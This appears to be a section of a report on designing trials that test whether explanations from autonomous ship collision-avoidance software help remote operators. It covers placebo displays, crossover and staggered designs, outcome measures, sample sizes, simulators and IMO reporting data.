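To find out whether reasons on the screen help its operators, a shipping company has to compare operators who see them with operators who don't, keeping the software and the rest of the display the same. None of the trials on the water reported such a comparison. Medicine is further ahead, at least in setting out the order of the steps. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist for the first small studies in which an AI system influences the care of real patients. It places these studies after silent running, in which the software works on live data without affecting care, and before large comparative trials.

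Researchers using the checklist report how they recruited and trained users, which software version ran, how often users departed from its advice and why, and what went wrong. The checklist has no item on explanations. The experts who developed it discussed interpretability and trust but left both out because the field has no accepted way to measure either. Vasey and colleagues also warn that following the checklist does not make a study sound, since it covers only reporting, not design. A trial of explanations at sea can therefore copy the sequence used in hospitals, but it needs its own comparison and measures.

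### Three displays

The trial needs three versions of the display. The first provides transparency alone, showing the planned track, the targets and the state of the sensors. The second adds the system's reason, such as "Starboard turn passes ship ahead at 0.6 miles; present course, 0.1 miles". The third replaces the reason with a placebo, a text that looks like a reason but tells the operator nothing new, such as "Changing course to starboard. Collision avoidance is active and is monitoring traffic". Both texts have 12 words and appear at the same moment.

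All three displays should show warnings such as "radar only, no camera match", because these describe what the system perceives. If the warnings appeared only with the explanation, evaluators would mistake the effect of the sensor information for an effect of the explanation.

The placebo is needed because any new text may make operators look at the screen longer or feel more confident. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), written explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence without improving accuracy on any of five tasks. A placebo text showed that the presence of text, not its content, caused the rise. The study used language models in place of human judges, so it is a better guide to experimental design than to how operators behave.

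*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) asked 189 online participants to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. One group also read useful explanations, another read placebo explanations, and the third read none. In ten further cases without help, the group that had read useful explanations made smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but its lead over the group without explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Comparing the useful explanations only with placebos would have overstated their benefit, because a placebo can distract people and worsen their decisions. The trial at sea therefore also needs to test the plain display, without any explanations.

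In a simulator, researchers could use a real explanation from a different encounter as the placebo. It would read exactly like a correct explanation, which makes the comparison stricter. On the water, this placebo would give false information to the person responsible for a ship, so a placebo there has to be true without explaining the system's decision.

### Crews take turns

In a crossover trial, every crew uses all three displays in turn, perhaps for four weeks each. There are six possible orders, so six crews could each follow a different one. The trial then compares each crew with itself, and a habitually slow crew affects the results for all three displays alike.

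Crews that switch between displays carry what they learn in one period into the next. Suppose a crew learns from the explanations in its first month that the software turns late for small boats. It will still know this when it uses the plain display in the second month, and researchers will wrongly attribute the benefit to that display. A break between periods works in drug trials because the drug leaves the body, but it does little to remove knowledge. Researchers can analyse only the first period, but this discards two thirds of the data.

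A stepped introduction avoids this problem. All crews start with transparency alone, and researchers randomly choose the month in which each crew gets the explanations. No crew has to give them up again, which suits a company that plans to introduce them anyway. To include the placebo, half the crews could see it for two months before they get the real explanations. The last crews may switch in winter or after a software update, which could also affect the results, so the analysis has to compare crews with and without explanations in the same month.

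If control-room operators switch between ships, researchers should randomly assign displays by crew rather than by vessel. Otherwise, one operator could face two different displays during a single watch.

### What to count

| Outcome | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | Share of sound manoeuvres that the operator lets go ahead |
| Correct override | Share of unsound manoeuvres that the operator stops or changes in time |
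| Time to a safe takeover | Seconds from the alert until the operator has control and has begun a manoeuvre that keeps the ship clear |
| CPA kept | Share of encounters in which the ship passes no closer than an agreed minimum |
| Needless interventions | Takeovers per 100 hours on watch while the system was coping soundly |

The acceptance rates in the earlier joint-accuracy calculation come from correct acceptance and correct override. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), researchers commonly measure trust with a single agreement rate instead of these two measures.

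The evaluation needs a judgement of which manoeuvres were sound. A panel of experienced navigators could make it from recordings, without knowing which display the operator had or how the encounter ended. The panel would also need the operator's reason for stepping in. Without it, the three officers in the study by Jose and colleagues who wanted to radio the other ships would count as mistaken.

The analysis of takeover time should include operators who never take over, recording that they had not done so by the time the encounter ended. Leaving them out would favour a display that made half the operators miss the alert and the other half respond quickly. For passing distance, the table uses an agreed minimum rather than the average because a larger distance is not always better. A very wide turn may bring the ship close to shallow water or a third vessel.

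The researchers should name one main outcome before the trial starts, because scoring the same answers differently can change the conclusion. In the pension study, Shymanski and colleagues also scored participants' answers by the bonus money they earned, which treated every error of four years or more alike. On that score, the useful explanations did beat no explanation (p = 0.036). For a ship, correct override is the natural main outcome, because catching the software's mistakes is the main reason for having an operator.

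Questionnaires are a secondary measure, because participants in the pension study found the placebos as satisfying as the useful explanations. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviews similar effects, including one experiment in which buttons that only seemed to control a social media feed increased people's feelings of control and trust. Operators' comments can still reveal why a display failed, as they did in Trondheim. Researchers can't use SAGAT on the water, because it works only in a simulator.

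### How many takeovers

Suppose 80 per cent of takeovers succeed with the plain display and 90 per cent with the explanation. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of cases in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

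Each group needs about 200 independent takeovers. If the trial compares the explanation with both the plain display and the placebo, each comparison needs a stricter test, so each group needs about 240 takeovers, or 720 across the three groups.

Takeovers by the same operator are not independent, because a quick operator tends to be quick every time. If each operator handles m takeovers and a share ρ of the variation in results comes from differences between operators, the required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table assumes that ρ is 0.1 and that each operator sees only one display.

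| Takeovers per operator | Takeovers per group | Operators per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 380 | 38 |
| 40 | 980 | 25 |

With this value of ρ, a group of 20 or fewer operators would be too small, however many takeovers each one made. A crossover trial needs fewer people because differences in skill cancel out when the same operators use every display. But operators also differ in how much an explanation helps them, and a handful of people is too few to estimate that variation.

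The analysis must also account for repeated encounters. Lukassen and colleagues had each forecast judged many times, so their statistical model gave each forecast its own difficulty. A ship trial would need a difficulty term for each encounter and a similar term for each operator.

The success rate in a small trial can be much higher than the true rate. All five participants in Trondheim took over without a collision. If the true success rate were only 55 per cent, five out of five would succeed about once in 20 trials (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 5 per cent threshold, the result is therefore compatible with any true rate from 55 per cent upwards.

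Long records without accidents also provide limited evidence. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent encounters (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A company with such a record can claim only that failures are probably rarer than 1 in 1,000. Showing that an explanation halves a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 47,000 encounters in each group.

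Correct override is also hard to measure in service because it can happen only when the software is wrong. If one in 100 proposed manoeuvres is unsound, researchers would need 20,000 encounters per group to collect 200 unsound proposals.

### Errors that nobody may provoke at sea

Researchers can't feed a false radar echo to a ship in traffic, so they need substitutes. The closest is to seed faults in a simulator. Researchers choose when to show a false echo or hide a fishing boat from the radar, then count how many operators notice.

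As in the earlier experiments, though, faults usually occur far more often than in service, because a realistic rate requires much more simulator time. If operators deal with ten encounters an hour and one in ten contains a fault, collecting 200 faults takes 200 hours of simulator time per group. If one in 100 contains a fault, it takes 2,000 hours. One compromise is to test at two fault rates and see whether the explanation helps less at the lower rate.

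Research on driving simulators distinguishes absolute validity, where people perform in the simulator just as they do on the road, from relative validity, where the difference between two conditions points the same way in both places. A bridge simulator may need only relative validity to compare displays. Researchers could check this by having the same operators handle ordinary encounters in the simulator and at sea, with and without the explanation. If takeovers averaged 12 seconds in the simulator and 20 at sea, but the explanation saved time in both, researchers could use the simulator to rank the displays but not to set a safe time limit. Because this check covers only ordinary encounters, they would still have to assume the simulator is valid for faults.

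In silent running, the software proposes manoeuvres and records its reasons using real traffic and real sensors, while a crew steers the ship without seeing either the proposals or the reasons. Engineers learn how often the software would have made a mistake, and they find faults like those that appeared only on the Scottish loch. Because nobody reads the explanations, silent running can't test whether they help. The software and the crew also can't be compared fairly once the crew acts. If the crew turns five minutes before the software would have, the software's later proposals respond to a situation that its own choice might have prevented.

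Researchers can then show recorded encounters to operators ashore. They stop each recording just before the decision and ask whether the operator would accept the proposed manoeuvre, using one display for some operators and another for the rest. This lets dozens of people judge the same mistake that the software made during silent running. However, the other ships in a recording can't respond to the operator's decision, so replay can measure acceptance and override but not passing distance. Operators also know that the clip was chosen for a reason, whereas on watch the hard part may be noticing that a decision is needed.

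Near-miss reports come from routine service and involve real consequences, but people can report only what they noticed. An operator who approves a turn to avoid a false echo, without realising it is false, won't report it. A good explanation could increase the number of reports by helping operators recognise problems, which a company might mistake for a decline in safety. Fear of blame reduces the number of reports. Software can reduce both distortions by flagging every pass closer than a set distance, and the company should publish hours and encounters alongside the number of near misses.

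No substitute for a live trial can test every step from a faithful explanation to a safer voyage, but each leaves different steps untested. Silent running can collect real mistakes and show how often they occur, replay can show which mistakes operators overlook, and a simulator can test whether operators who notice them still have time to act. A live trial can then focus on ordinary takeovers, which happen often enough to measure.

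### Consent, secrecy and updates

Vasey and colleagues concluded that the clinicians who use an AI system are participants in the study, as well as the patients, and that researchers might reasonably ask for their consent. Operators are in a similar position, because the trial records their mistakes. An operator whose job depends on the company may find it hard to refuse to take part. An outside body should therefore hold the personal data, and the company should agree in writing not to use it for discipline or promotion.

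Operators can consent to a placebo without knowing when they will see it, if they know that the display will change and that some versions contain less information. Withholding explanations from some crews is fair as long as nobody knows whether explanations help. The crews of passing ships can't consent, which is another reason to test deliberate faults only ashore. Someone independent of the manufacturer should review the results during the trial and have the power to stop it if one display leads to more dangerous passes.

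Manufacturers will want to protect their cost functions and may be reluctant to publish how often their software is wrong. They can keep the cost functions confidential, but the trial requires a public plan, registered before the first watch, and the number of correct and incorrect decisions for each display. If the manufacturer can veto publication, unfavourable trials may go unpublished.

If a software update arrives together with the explanation, evaluators cannot tell which of them changed the operators' behaviour. DECIDE-AI asks for the date and reason of every change during a study and for any change in results that followed. Its experts accepted that developers may improve a system between rounds of an early study, but considered changes during a comparative trial questionable unless the study plan provides for them. On ships, the manufacturer could freeze the software during the comparison,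 except for urgent safety fixes. All crews would receive each fix on the same day, and evaluators would analyse the periods before and after it separately.

Some harm may appear only after months. Survey respondents in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* worried about loss of skill, and explanations could speed up that loss by replacing operators' own reasoning. Researchers could bring operators back to the simulator every three months to handle encounters without the system's advice. In the earlier joint-accuracy example, a fall in operators' own accuracy from 80 to about 62 per cent would erase the explanation's gain. Crews with the plain display need the same test, because supervising automation may erode skill with or without explanations.

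Repeated tests would also show how long operators take to learn the display. DECIDE-AI calls for these learning curves, which help researchers decide when to start a comparison. If the advantage over the placebo appears only in the third month, a four-week trial will miss it. If both texts help at first and neither does later, the early benefit probably came from novelty.

### What the experience-building phase could record

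The IMO could use the MASS Code's experience-building phase to collect such data from many companies. According to the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the working group planned for December is due to draft a reporting template, including the data fields, and specify a shared data repository. Some delegates wanted reporting to be standardised and based on operational experience, without overburdening those who have to report.

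The draft instructions for the working group don't mention explanations. A short record for each alert and proposed manoeuvre would be enough to study explanations, and software could fill in nearly all of it.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Software version, display version, and whether the display gave a reason | Separates the effect of an explanation from that of an update |
| Hours on watch, vessels per operator and all encounters, including uneventful ones | Turns counts into rates |
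| Proposed manoeuvre, predicted CPA and the sensors that detected each target | Lets a panel judge later whether the manoeuvre was sound |
| Times of the alert, the explanation and the takeover | Shows whether the reason arrived before the decision |
| Operator's decision, with one reason from a short list | Distinguishes a suspected fault from an agreement by radio |
| Actual passing distance | Shows whether the ship kept the agreed minimum |
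| Anonymous code for the operator | Lets analysts allow for repeated measures |

Companies would have to extract these records before the Code's 30-day minimum for keeping logs runs out and they delete the rest.

One company will rarely have enough data. The committee's report mentions a Japanese project, MEGURI 2040, whose current trials involve four vessels and two remote operations centres. If each vessel had two takeovers a week, the project would record 416 in a year. That would be just enough for two groups of 200 if the takeovers were independent, but they would all come from operators at the same two centres. Pooling records from several countries would help if every company filled in the same fields.

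Pooled records could still mislead, because companies that install explanations may also train their operators better or sail in quieter waters. A flag state could reduce this problem by asking companies that plan to introduce explanations to switch them on for one crew at a time, in random order. According to the IMO Maritime Safety Committee, several delegations considered the timetable for the mandatory code unrealistic and suggested that the code enter into force in 2036 instead of 2032. Even with the 2032 date, a staggered introduction that began in 2027 could produce a full year of results before the code was fully drafted.
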